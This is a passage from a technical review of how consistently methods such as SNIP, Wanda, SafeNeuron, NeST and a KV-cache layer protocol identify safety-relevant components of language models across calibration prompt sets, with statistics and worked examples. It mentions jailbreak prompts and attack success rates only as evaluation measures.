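A repair that selects a few attention heads from the very top of a ranking should therefore be more likely to select the same heads from a second calibration sample. Wei and colleagues rank weights within each row and set their cutoff much further down, where the scores are probably closer together. A repair needs only the right set of weights, which is easier to identify than their exact order. But in rows that have little to do with safety, the ranking may be almost entirely noise.

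### Why the highest scores are too high

A component can rank near the top because its true score is high or because the error in its estimate happened to be positive. Usually both contribute, so the top scores overstate the true values on average, even when each score is an unbiased estimate.

When the calibration set is small, sampling error alone can make one layer stand out. Suppose that all 28 layers of a model have the same true flip rate of 20%, and that their errors are independent. With 20 prompts, the highest of the 28 measured rates will average about 39%, nearly double the true rate, so an engineer could reasonably mistake that layer for a special one. The highest rate will average about 31% with 63 prompts and 24% with 520.

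The overstatement also inflates the expected benefit of the repair. If an engineer adds up the flips attributed to the selected layers using the same prompts that selected them, the total will be too high, and more so with fewer prompts. A second set of prompts, not used in the ranking, gives an unbiased estimate.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The formulas above treat n as a number of independent prompts. Collections of harmful prompts often contain several versions of the same request, and a component's score on one version is a good guide to its score on the others. If the set consists of groups of m related prompts, and the scores within a group have correlation r, the set is worth about

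$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent prompts. Take 128 prompts that are really 32 requests, each worded in four ways, and let r be 0.8. The effective sample size is about 38. For two components with Δ/s of 0.2, the chance of a wrong order is then 11%, not the 1% that the count of 128 suggests.

More rewordings would barely increase the effective sample size. Ten versions of each of the 32 requests would make 320 prompts with an effective size of about 39. No number of rewordings could raise it above 40, because they reduce only the variation within each request, not the variation between requests.

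### Measuring agreement between rankings

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, call a selection method unstable if a small change in the data leads to a large change in what it selects. The features are the input variables of a statistical model, such as genes or clinical measurements. Most measures of ranking instability come from research on feature selection.

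The simplest measure compares two selected sets, $S_1$ and $S_2$. It is the intersection over union, or IoU, also known as the Jaccard index:

$$\text{IoU}(S_1,S_2)=\frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of components in a set. IoU runs from 0, when the sets have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. When two sets of equal size partly overlap, their IoU is lower than the fraction of components they share, so reading it as a percentage of agreement understates the overlap. If two such sets share two thirds of their members, their IoU is 0.5. In the bell-curve example, where the sets shared 77% of their members, the IoU is about 0.63.

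Other measures compare complete orderings. Spearman's rho, which *A comparative study on feature selection for a risk prediction model* (2024) describes as the most widely used measure for two ranked lists, depends on how far each component moves. For N components without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between component i's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau is instead the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is closely related to the swap probability. A tau of 0.8, for example, means that one pair in ten changes order. Both measures equal 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

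Neither is a good guide to what a repair will change. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) notes that Kendall's tau gives every rank the same importance, although a disagreement near the top matters more to someone who will use only the top items. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for comparing lists such as the results of two search engines. At each depth d, it takes the proportion $A_d$ of the top d items that the lists share, then averages these proportions with weights that shrink further down. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) writes the formula as

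$$\text{RBO}=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}A_d\,p^{d}$$

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list.

An extreme example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose that, in a ranking of 1,000 components, the top ten trade places with the next ten and the order within each group stays the same. A repair that acts on the top ten would then change none of the components it would have changed before.

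| Measure | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.99999 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.9996 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.25 |
| IoU of the top ten | 0 |

When a method selects components by a sharp cutoff and treats them all alike, IoU at that cutoff is the most direct measure of stability. Rank-biased overlap is more useful when the number of components to repair is undecided, or when higher-ranked components receive a stronger repair. A high rank correlation over all components is weak evidence that the selected set is stable, because most of it can come from thousands of components that nobody would select.

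An IoU also needs a baseline. Two sets that each contain a random share q of the components will overlap by accident. Both contain a given component with probability q², and at least one contains it with probability 2q − q², so the expected IoU is about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}$$

Two sets chosen at random have an expected IoU of 0.026 when each holds 5% of the components, and 0.43 when each holds 60%, the usual share in Q-resafe. An IoU of 0.43 would therefore be strong agreement for a method that selects 5% of the components but no better than chance for Q-resafe.

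Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this. If each set has k of the N components and the two share r of them, the index is

$$K=\frac{rN-k^2}{k(N-k)}$$

Kuncheva's index is 0 on average for random sets and 1 for identical ones. In a model with 1,000 components, two sets of 50 that share 37 have an IoU (the Jaccard measure) of 0.59, and two sets of 600 that share 440 have an IoU of 0.58. Kuncheva's index is 0.73 for the small sets and 0.33 for the large ones. According to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), these two measures appear to be the most widely accepted ways to compare selected sets.

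Even a corrected index measures only how much the selected sets overlap, and different components may serve the same function. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 breast cancer samples and repeatedly derived lists of genes that predict the course of the disease. Lists derived from 600 samples overlapped by only 16.6% on average, yet even with 300 samples, predictions from different lists agreed 94.6% of the time. Repairs based on different sets of components could similarly be equally safe, but only testing the repaired models can establish that.

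### Comparing more than two sets

With several calibration sets, an engineer can compute the IoU for every pair and take the average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, do this for circuits. They draw four samples of 1,000 prompts from a collection of about 10,000, find a circuit from each, and average the six pairwise values. Li, Su and colleagues use a many-way version for safety components. They divide the number of components common to all n selected sets by the number that appear in at least one:

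$$\text{IoU}(S_1,\dots,S_n)=\frac{|S_1\cap\dots\cap S_n|}{|S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n|}$$

This measure is much stricter, because a component missing from just one of ten sets no longer counts as shared, and a component found in only one set still enlarges the union.

Suppose that half of each selected set is a core that stays the same across calibration sets. The other half comes from a pool of borderline components twice its size, and each of these has a 50% chance of being selected in each draw.

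| Number of sets compared | Expected IoU |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.33 |

The method is equally unstable in every row. A ten-way IoU of 0.33 and an average pairwise IoU of 0.60 can describe the same results, so studies that use different versions of IoU aren't comparable on this measure. The values level off at one third, which is the size of the core divided by the combined size of the core and the pool. When a many-way IoU stops falling as more sets are added, it may mean only that every borderline component has been selected at least once and left out at least once, while chance still determines half of each selected set.

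One advantage of the many-way version is that chance contributes almost nothing to it. Ten random sets that each hold 60% of the components have an expected IoU of about 0.006, compared with 0.43 for two such sets.

### The bootstrap

An engineer with only one calibration set can still estimate how much the ranking would change in another draw. The bootstrap treats the set as a stand-in for the collection it came from and draws new sets from it:

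1. Score every component on each of the n prompts, and keep the separate scores.
2. Draw n prompts from the set at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Recompute the overall scores from this resample, rank the components and apply the usual cut.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, often 1,000.
5. Count how often each component is above the cut, record the range of its ranks, and average the IoU over pairs of resamples.

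*Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses this procedure to check which patient measurements a prediction model relies on. For attention heads, the procedure requires storing only a few scores and doesn't require running the model again. For single weights, 7 billion scores on each of 128 prompts come to almost 900 billion numbers, so an engineer would probably have to restrict the check to a sample of rows. Stability selection uses the frequencies from step 5 to choose the components.

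Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped circuit discovery in three models on three tasks, with 100 resamples each. The average pairwise IoU was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits found from newly generated datasets agreed better, at 0.79. This is surprising because new datasets have sampling noise too, and it is a reason not to treat the bootstrap figure as a direct forecast of how well circuits from new datasets would agree.

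A resample has fewer distinct prompts than the original set. The chance that n draws all miss a particular prompt is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so a resample of 200 holds only about 127 different prompts, or 63%. The repeated prompts do little harm to an average but can distort other statistics. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, used 200 safety prompts to count how many directions are needed to describe most of the change that safety training makes to a model's activations. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the full set gave 17 directions, but the resamples averaged 14.5, and 95% of them fell between 13 and 16.

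The problem is worse for Zhao and colleagues' rule, which selects only neurons that are active on every prompt. A resample contains no new prompts, so every neuron selected using the original 200 would be selected in every resample, even if the next new prompt would eliminate it.

Near-ties cause a different error. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, show that the ordinary bootstrap is overconfident about items whose true scores are very close. If two components, A and B, have equal true scores, each would lead in half of fresh calibration sets. In any one set, one of them leads by chance, and the resamples are centered on that lead. If A leads B by Z standard errors, with Z negative when A trails, then A leads in a proportion of about Φ(Z) of the resamples. Z follows a standard normal distribution, so this proportion is uniformly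 distributed between 0 and 1. One time in ten, the bootstrap will therefore put the same one of the two tied components ahead in at least 95% of resamples.

Their remedy is to draw smaller resamples, of m prompts instead of n, which changes the proportion to about $\Phi(Z\sqrt{m/n})$ and brings it closer to one half. They tried this on a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results, where the ordinary bootstrap gave 95% prediction intervals that averaged more than 14 places. With resamples about a third of the original size, the intervals were 58% longer on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. Choosing m is a compromise because smaller resamples also make real differences look less certain.

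Hall and Miller also warn about problems with far more items than observations, which include any ranking of weights. Resampling whole prompts gives every component the same resample, which can introduce spurious correlations between their errors. They suggest resampling each item separately when the items are only weakly related. That may not suit a language model, where one prompt can raise or lower many components' scores together.

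If the calibration set contains near-duplicates, such as four wordings of each request, the engineer should resample requests and keep each request's wordings together. Resampling single prompts would treat 128 related prompts as independent and make the ranking look more stable than it is.

Resampling a calibration set cannot reveal the effect of a type of prompt that the set lacks. A type that makes up 2% of a large collection has a 67% chance of being absent from a random set of 20 prompts, and an 8% chance of being absent from a set of 128. If the collection lacks the type, every sample from it will too. The omission can have large consequences. Wu and colleagues found that two groups of sentence templates for the same grammar task used circuits in GPT-2 small with almost no overlap. Bootstrapping prompts from only one group would not have revealed this difference.

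### A stability check on a recommendation model

In *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*, Le, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide one of the more thorough published checks of a head ranking, though for product recommendations rather than safety. They merge a model that reasons at length before predicting a customer's rating with one that predicts it directly, to shorten the reasoning without damaging the heads it depends on. To find those heads, they run 500 example prompts and score each of 576 heads by how often its strongest attention falls on the earlier text the model is drawing on as it writes.

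To test whether 500 examples are enough, they rerank the heads using random subsamples of music reviews, with three random seeds for each size, and compare each ranking with the one from all 500. The first three columns below give their results, and the last is a calculation explained under the table.

| Subsample size | IoU of the top 29 heads | Spearman's rho | Size of two separate draws that would differ as much |
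|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.964 | 250 |
| 200 | 0.933 | 0.979 | about 670 |
| 300 | 0.956 | 0.989 | 1,500 |
| 400 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 4,000 |

Agreement is high throughout, but the comparison is generous because each subsample is part of the set it is compared with. A subsample of 400 shares 400 of the 500 examples with the full set, so the two rankings can differ only through the remaining 100. If a score is an average with variance σ² across examples, the difference between a subsample's score and the full set's has variance

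$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{500}\right)$$

For two separate draws of n examples, the variance would be 2σ²/n, which is ten times as large at n = 400. The agreement in the last row is therefore what we would expect if two engineers had each collected 4,000 examples separately. Agreement also has to reach 1 at n = 500, however noisy the scores are, so the rise towards 1 in the table is not in itself evidence that 500 examples are enough.

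The IoU values also reflect very few changed heads. Two sets of 29 heads that differ by one head share 28 of the 30 distinct heads between them, for an IoU of 0.933. The results for 100 and 200 examples therefore mean that one head changed in every run, and the 0.956 for 300 examples means that one head changed in two of the three runs.

Le and colleagues also drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples from the 500 examples. Of the top 29 heads, 28 were in the top 29 again in at least 900 resamples. More convincingly, when they ranked the heads separately on reviews of music, books and local businesses, calibration sets with no examples in common, the top-29 lists still had an average pairwise IoU of 0.87, a difference of about two heads.

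This ranking does seem stable, perhaps because its scores are heavy-tailed, which makes the leading ranks reliable. The top 5% of heads accounted for about 78% of the total score. Each example also includes a long passage of reasoning, so a head can score at many points, whereas a refusal may depend on its first few words. Le and colleagues kept only examples in which the model had predicted the rating correctly and written its reasoning in the expected format, which probably made the examples more alike. They tested no set smaller than 100, so their results are weak evidence about a safety repair that ranks components on 20 or 63 prompts.

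## How far the selected components agree across calibration sets

Li, Su and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether different calibration sets select the same components. They reason that if a model's safety depends on one particular group of components, any reasonable collection of harmful prompts should lead to that group.

### Four methods, ten calibration sets each

Li, Su and colleagues gave each of four selection methods ten calibration sets of equal size. One set came from the data the method's inventors had used, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labeled by type and severity of harm. The table shows the ten-way IoU for the three methods that produced a result. Each range covers three or four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs.

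| Method | What it selects | Examples per set | Ten-way IoU | After utility subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron (Zhao and colleagues) | neurons | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR (Yi and colleagues) | weights of a trained adapter | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Every method selected some of the same components from all ten calibration sets, whereas ten random selections would share almost none. But the overlap was often small. SNIP's IoU was 0.28, meaning that only 28 of every 100 weights it selected from at least one calibration set appeared in all ten selections.

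NLSR had the largest calibration sets, and all ten came from PKU-SafeRLHF, yet it had the lowest agreement, with an IoU of 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.39 on Llama-3-8B and 0.01 on Mistral-7B. Part of the reason may be that NLSR ranks the entries of an adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product changes the model. Different pairs can have the same product, so two adapters could change the model in the same way even if their largest entries are in different positions. A low IoU would then exaggerate the difference between the repairs.

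For SNIP and Wanda, a tighter cutoff gave worse agreement. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the same percentage for the safety and utility cutoffs:

| Share of weights selected | SNIP | SNIP after utility subtraction | Wanda | Wanda after utility subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 3% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
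| 6% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

A likely explanation is that a smaller proportion of a larger selection lies close to the cutoff. If the scores followed a bell curve, the share of selected weights in a narrow band at the cutoff would be about a third lower when selecting the top 9% than when selecting the top 1%. The few most extreme scores can still be the most reliable part of a ranking, but the top 1% of a model with 7 billion weights contains tens of millions of weights.

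Li, Su and colleagues repeated the SNIP and Wanda tests with five different samples from the original source, and the IoU before subtraction had a standard deviation of at most 0.006. The other nine sets stayed the same each time, so this standard deviation understates how much the IoU would vary with ten new sets.

### Why Wanda's selections agree better than SNIP's

Wanda's selections agreed better than SNIP's at every cutoff. The more important reason is probably that Wanda estimates far fewer quantities from the prompts. The sizes of the weights, which don't change with the prompts, may also steady Wanda's scores, but they can't fully explain the difference because SNIP multiplies by them too. Both explanations are inferences that Li, Su and colleagues did not test.

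Research on pruning gives some indirect support. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced Wanda, compares it with SparseGPT over five calibration samples. With half of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, the standard deviation of perplexity was 0.01 for Wanda and 0.03 for SparseGPT. When pruning removed two weights from every group of four, the figures were 0.05 and 0.23. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports a larger contrast on LLaMA-3.1-8B with 60% of the weights removed. Changing the kind of calibration data moved the model's average score by 4.4 points under Wanda and 18.8 under SparseGPT. But SparseGPT also uses the calibration data to adjust the remaining weights, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the ranking, and neither includes SNIP.

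A ranking can be stable without being good. In the LLaMA-3.1-8B test, Wanda's best result, 38.5, was below SparseGPT's worst, 40.0. In the extreme case, ranking weights by size alone would give an IoU of exactly 1 for any ten calibration sets because it ignores the prompts, but it would be useless for locating safety-relevant weights. Some of Wanda's agreement may also come from weight size, which is the same whatever the prompts are.

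### What the calibration sets agreed on

Utility subtraction, which removes the components that also rank high on ordinary prompts, lowered agreement for every method. At the 5% cutoffs, close to the best settings Wei and colleagues found, SNIP's IoU fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and Wanda's from 0.66 to 0.34. The fall was steeper for neurons, with SafeNeuron's IoU dropping from 0.62 to 0.16 in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

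Li, Su and colleagues subtracted the same utility set from all ten safety sets, so noise in the utility scores can't explain the fall. The common core must have contained a higher proportion of utility components than the rest of the selections did. It is possible to work out how high that proportion was, at a minimum. Suppose the ten neuron selections in Llama-2-7B-Chat contain 100 different neurons between them. At an IoU of 0.62, 62 are common to all ten and 38 are not. Even if subtraction removed none of the 38, only about 7 of the common neurons could remain, since

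$$\frac{7}{7+38}\approx 0.16$$

At least 55 of the 62 common neurons (89%) were therefore also utility neurons. The same calculation gives more than 80% for each of the other three models, so most of the common neurons were not specific to safety. For weights at the 5% cutoffs in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap is at least 73% of Wanda's common core and at least 47% of SNIP's.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar overlap using a different method in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, which has also appeared as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. Of the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most during safety training, about 15,000 were also among the 20,000 that changed most when the model was trained for helpfulness instead. In Llama2-7B-chat, Wei and colleagues found that the top safety and utility weights overlapped more in the attention layers than in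 the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Subtraction may therefore remove more of the selected weights from the attention layers.

Two engineers who use subtraction in a repair would probably see less agreement than Li, Su and colleagues did, because each would also draw a different utility set.

### New samples and new kinds of harm

Nine of the ten calibration sets were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the tenth came from the original paper. To separate the effect of resampling from the effect of changing the source, Li, Su and colleagues added the sets one at a time and measured how much the IoU fell. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after utility subtraction, the IoU fell by 3.3% when the last set added was a PKU-SafeRLHF sample and by 23.7% when it was the original paper's set.

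These are relative falls, and both orders end with the same ten sets and the same IoU of about 0.19. The nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples must therefore have had an IoU of about 0.25 before the tenth set was added. The change of source reduced the overlap, but the selections from the nine single-source samples already differed on most of the neurons.

SafeNeuron's rule that a neuron must be active on every prompt probably contributes to this. As calculated earlier, a neuron that is active on 99% of harmful prompts has a 13% chance of being active on all 200 in a sample. On average, it would meet the rule in about one of the nine samples, which adds it to the union but almost never to the intersection.

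Li, Su and colleagues also measured how similar the calibration sets were in meaning. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and compared the average list for each set. The averages for the nine samples were nearly identical, and the average for the original set was only slightly different. Yet the IoU between the neurons selected with the original set and those selected with any of the nine samples was at least 0.10 lower than the IoU for any two of the nine.

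They tested this further with calibration sets that each covered a single kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, they used five sets of 128 examples, on cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. For SafeNeuron, they used twelve sets of 200, on topics including copyright, privacy and white-collar crime. They then calculated, over all pairs of sets, the correlation between how similar two sets were in meaning and how much the components selected with them overlapped.

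| Method | Pairs of sets | Correlation between similarity and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 10 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Wanda | 10 | 0.74–0.77 |
| SafeNeuron | 66 | 0.12–0.28 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that SNIP and Wanda are more sensitive to the subject of the prompts, and that SafeNeuron may respond more to patterns internal to the model. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak. SNIP's correlations on Llama-2-7B-Chat were not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.13. With ten independent pairs, a correlation of 0.68 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.92, which overlaps the interval for SafeNeuron's 0.28. But the pairs aren't independent, because each of the five sets appears in four of them. The methods also had different lists of harms, so their results are not directly comparable.

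The correlation for Wanda is the most useful of these results for someone choosing calibration prompts. It suggests that a set about drugs and a set about violence will lead to different weights partly because their topics differ. Adding more prompts about drugs would not remove that difference.

### The layer method

The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of neighbouring layers responsible for safety. Li, Su and colleagues could repeat only half of the method. Its first stage looks for the layers where the model's activations on harmful prompts begin to separate from those on harmless ones. This worked with all ten calibration sets, and the separation began and levelled off at similar layers each time.

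In the second stage, the engineer finds the exact boundaries by multiplying the weights in a run of layers by a constant and counting how many harmless prompts the model refuses. The prompts are chosen to sound alarming, such as a question about killing a Python process. The upper boundary is normally the layer where refusals peak. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li, Su and colleagues wrote two replacements, one that searches for stock phrases and one that uses GPT-4 as a judge. Neither reproduced the published results, although GPT-4's judgements closely matched a person's on 100 prompts for each model.

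A further test used two new sets of 731 prompts. In Llama 2, refusals peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, depending on the prompts, and a single set could produce several peaks. In Llama 3, the peaks were at layers 13, 16 and 28. Ranking only 32 layers with several hundred prompts therefore did not guarantee a stable answer in Llama 2.

### What this design leaves open

Li, Su and colleagues never vary the number of examples for a given method. Their sets range from 100 to 2,000 examples, but the scores, components and cutoffs change along with the size, so the results can't show how many examples a method needs. Running SNIP on ten sets each of 128, 512 and 2,048 prompts from one source would show how much of the disagreement is sampling error. If the IoU leveled off well below 1 as the sets grew, something other than sample size would have to account for the remaining disagreement.

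They also leave the connection between overlap and safety to later work. They suggest that the boundary of a safety region may be too vague to locate precisely, or that other neurons may take over when an engineer freezes the selected ones. In either case, selections with a low IoU could still produce equally safe models.

### NeST's neurons agree much better

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *NeST* much higher agreement for a method that selects neurons with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They run an equal number of each through the model and record every feed-forward neuron's maximum activation on each prompt, because averaging over the whole prompt would dilute a strong response to one or two telling words.

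They then train a separate probe for each layer's activations. The probe learns a weight $w_i$ for each neuron i, which is large and positive if high activation suggests a harmful prompt. They standardize the weights within the layer and keep the neurons for which

$$z_i=\frac{w_i-\mu}{\sigma}>3$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probe's weights. On a bell curve, about one neuron in 740 would pass. Neurons with similar activation patterns go into a cluster, and further training on refusals and helpful answers applies one shared correction to each cluster while the rest of the model stays frozen. In ten text models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%. Behrouzi and colleagues also reused the neurons they had found in each original model to repair a fine-tuned version of it, which lowered the average rate from 53.8% to 0.8%.

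Two tests checked the selection. One changed only the random seed used to train the probe. The other replaced the harmful prompts from CatHarmfulQA with prompts from the LLM-LAT harmful dataset and kept the harmless prompts the same.

| Model | IoU across probe seeds | IoU across harmful datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.905 | 0.908 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.876 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.633 | 0.839 |
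| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.674 | 0.933 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.735 | 0.893 |
| Phi-4 | 0.684 | 0.917 |
| gemma-2b-it | 0.789 | 0.887 |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.859 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| Average | 0.768 | 0.902 |

Strangely, in nine of the ten models, replacing the harmful prompts changed the selection less than retraining the probe on the same prompts did. The most plausible explanation is that the dataset test used the same seed for both probes. If so, an engineer who collected new prompts and also trained with a new seed would see lower agreement than the right-hand column shows.

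When a layer has more neurons than there are prompts, many different probes can separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones perfectly. The seed affects which one training finds, because it sets the starting point. The ranking can therefore change with the seed even when the calibration set stays the same.

Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds mainly to neurons near the threshold and to redundant neurons. This is reasonable, since errors concentrate at a cutoff, but they don't report the scores of the neurons that changed. Redundancy could move a neuron from well above the threshold with one seed to well below it with another, because when two neurons respond to the same prompts, a probe can put most of its weight on either. The borderline neurons seem to be useful. When they lowered the threshold from 3 to 2, which admits more of these neurons, the average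 attack success rate fell from 1.1% to 0.5%. Raising the threshold to 4 increased the rate to 3.7%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the gap comes from comparing two selections in one study and ten in the other. In the earlier example of a stable core with a pool of borderline components, a ten-way IoU of 0.33 went with a pairwise IoU of 0.60. The same assumptions give a rough conversion for the other results:

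| Result | Reported IoU | Approximate IoU on the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46, ten-way | 0.56–0.69, pairwise |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72, ten-way | 0.75–0.85, pairwise |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62, ten-way | 0.70–0.79, pairwise |
| NeST, across seeds | 0.77 average, pairwise | 0.58, ten-way |
| NeST, across datasets | 0.90 average, pairwise | 0.81, ten-way |

After this conversion, NeST's agreement across seeds is about the same as SafeNeuron's across calibration sets. NeST's agreement across datasets is still higher than any Li, Su and colleagues found, so the choice of measure explains much but not all of the gap.

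The dataset comparison was also a less demanding test. Both runs used the same harmless prompts, which normally make up half of the probe's training data, and the comparison covered only two harmful collections, both consisting of plain requests. Li, Su and colleagues replaced every prompt in the safety set. But even their nine samples from one source gave substantially different results after subtraction, so greater differences between datasets can't be the whole explanation.

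Component size doesn't distinguish the studies well, since NeST and SafeNeuron both select neurons. In the results of Li, Su and colleagues, single weights selected with Wanda agreed about as well as neurons did, while the search for whole layers gave no consistent answer.

The scoring rule is a more likely explanation. NeST trains its probe on harmful and harmless prompts together, so a neuron that is active on both gets little weight. SafeNeuron scores neurons on harmful prompts alone and then removes the general-purpose ones, which account for most of the agreement across calibration sets. A single odd prompt can also eliminate a neuron under SafeNeuron's rule, whereas in a probe it is only one of many training examples.

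The cutoff may help NeST too, if a few neurons have probe weights far above the rest. Behrouzi and colleagues do not show whether this is the case, but Chen, Wang and colleagues found such a pattern in their scores. In Llama2-7B, only 876 of about 341,000 neurons had a score above 0.1, while the cutoff for the top 20,000 was about 0.035. When they repeated the model's training with five random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%, and the rank correlation was above 0.95. That result shows the effect of randomness in training, not the effect of which 200 prompts they used for scoring. Their training method could only rescale each neuron's activation, which probably made the five models more alike than ordinary training would have.

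There is also some evidence that the scoring rule affects stability when the datasets are the same. Zhou and colleagues ranked attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat on different collections of harmful prompts, using their two ways of masking a head. The top heads were fairly consistent across collections when they flattened the head's attention, but varied more when they shrank its output. They give no IoU for either ranking. Masking one to five of the heads chosen by flattening raised the attack success rate by an average of 0.68 on one collection and 0.63 on another. For the heads chosen by shrinking, the increases were 0.02 and zero. One would expect such small effects on safety if the heads in this less stable ranking came out on top largely because of noise.

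## A worked case: choosing which layers to protect from 20 to 63 prompts

Layers should be easier to rank correctly than weights, because a model has only a few dozen layers. Xu and colleagues rank layers to decide how to repair a model after quantizing its key-value cache. They publish the number of refusals that flip at each layer, so we can see how much the decision depends on a few prompts.

### What the cache holds, and how rounding damages it

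Each time a language model generates a token, every layer uses information from the earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing that information, the layer stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which is used to determine how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is the information the layer takes from it. These lists form the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. *Kitty*, by Xia, Wu and colleagues, calls the cache a dominant memory bottleneck. According to Xu and colleagues, the main programs for serving language models now routinely quantize it.

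Each position in a key or value list is called a channel. A quantizer with b bits rounds a channel's numbers to evenly spaced levels, and under per-tensor quantization every channel in a layer has the same spacing:

$$\text{step}=\frac{R}{2^b-1}$$

R is the range of the widest channel. Suppose R is 70 and b is 3, so the step is 10. A channel whose numbers span only 5 units then has at most two levels and loses most of its information. Per-channel quantization gives each channel its own step, which for this one would be about 0.7.

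Finer spacing should therefore restore refusals if they depend on narrow channels, but do little if they depend on the widest channels, which already had nearly the best spacing available. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute the loss of refusals to this one property, the overlap between the channels that carry refusal and the unusually wide ones.

### The four-step protocol

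1. Scan the layers. Quantize one layer at a time, leave the others at 16 bits, and measure the refusal flip rate on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the highest rate is the critical layer.
2. Count the layers with flip rates above 10% and above 20%. Four or more above 20% suggest that the damage is spread across the model.
3. At the critical layer, compare the flip rates under the two kinds of quantization on 20 prompts, and calculate the Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

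$$\text{PCR}=1-\frac{\text{flip rate, per-channel}}{\text{flip rate, per-tensor}}$$

4. Choose a repair from the PCR and the number of affected layers.

A PCR of 100% means finer spacing prevents every flip, and zero means it prevents none on balance. The repairs keep chosen layers at 16 bits and also use Group-64, which gives each group of 64 neighbouring channels its own spacing. Group-64 adds about 3% to the memory the cache needs.

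| PCR | Up to three layers above 20% | Four or more layers above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | critical layers at 16 bits | critical layers at 16 bits |
| 30–70% | Group-64, with the top layer at 16 bits | top three layers at 16 bits, Group-64 elsewhere |
| Over 70% | Group-64 alone | top three or four layers at 16 bits, Group-64 elsewhere |

The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. Xu and colleagues derived the thresholds from eight models in the same study, so those models can't provide an independent test of them.

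They wrote 63 prompts for calibration: 19 direct harmful requests, 21 attempts to obtain private information and 23 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Before quantization, Gemma-2-9B refuses 56 of them but Mixtral-8x7B refuses only 32, so some flip rates are based on far fewer than the recommended 50 prompts.

### How much safety the repairs recovered

Xu and colleagues tested the repairs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, with each model at a bit-width between 2 and 4. Recovery is the proportion of flips that the repair prevented.

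| Model | PCR | Repair | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | layers 0–1 at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | Group-64 | 46.2% | 2.5% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | layers 0–14 at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
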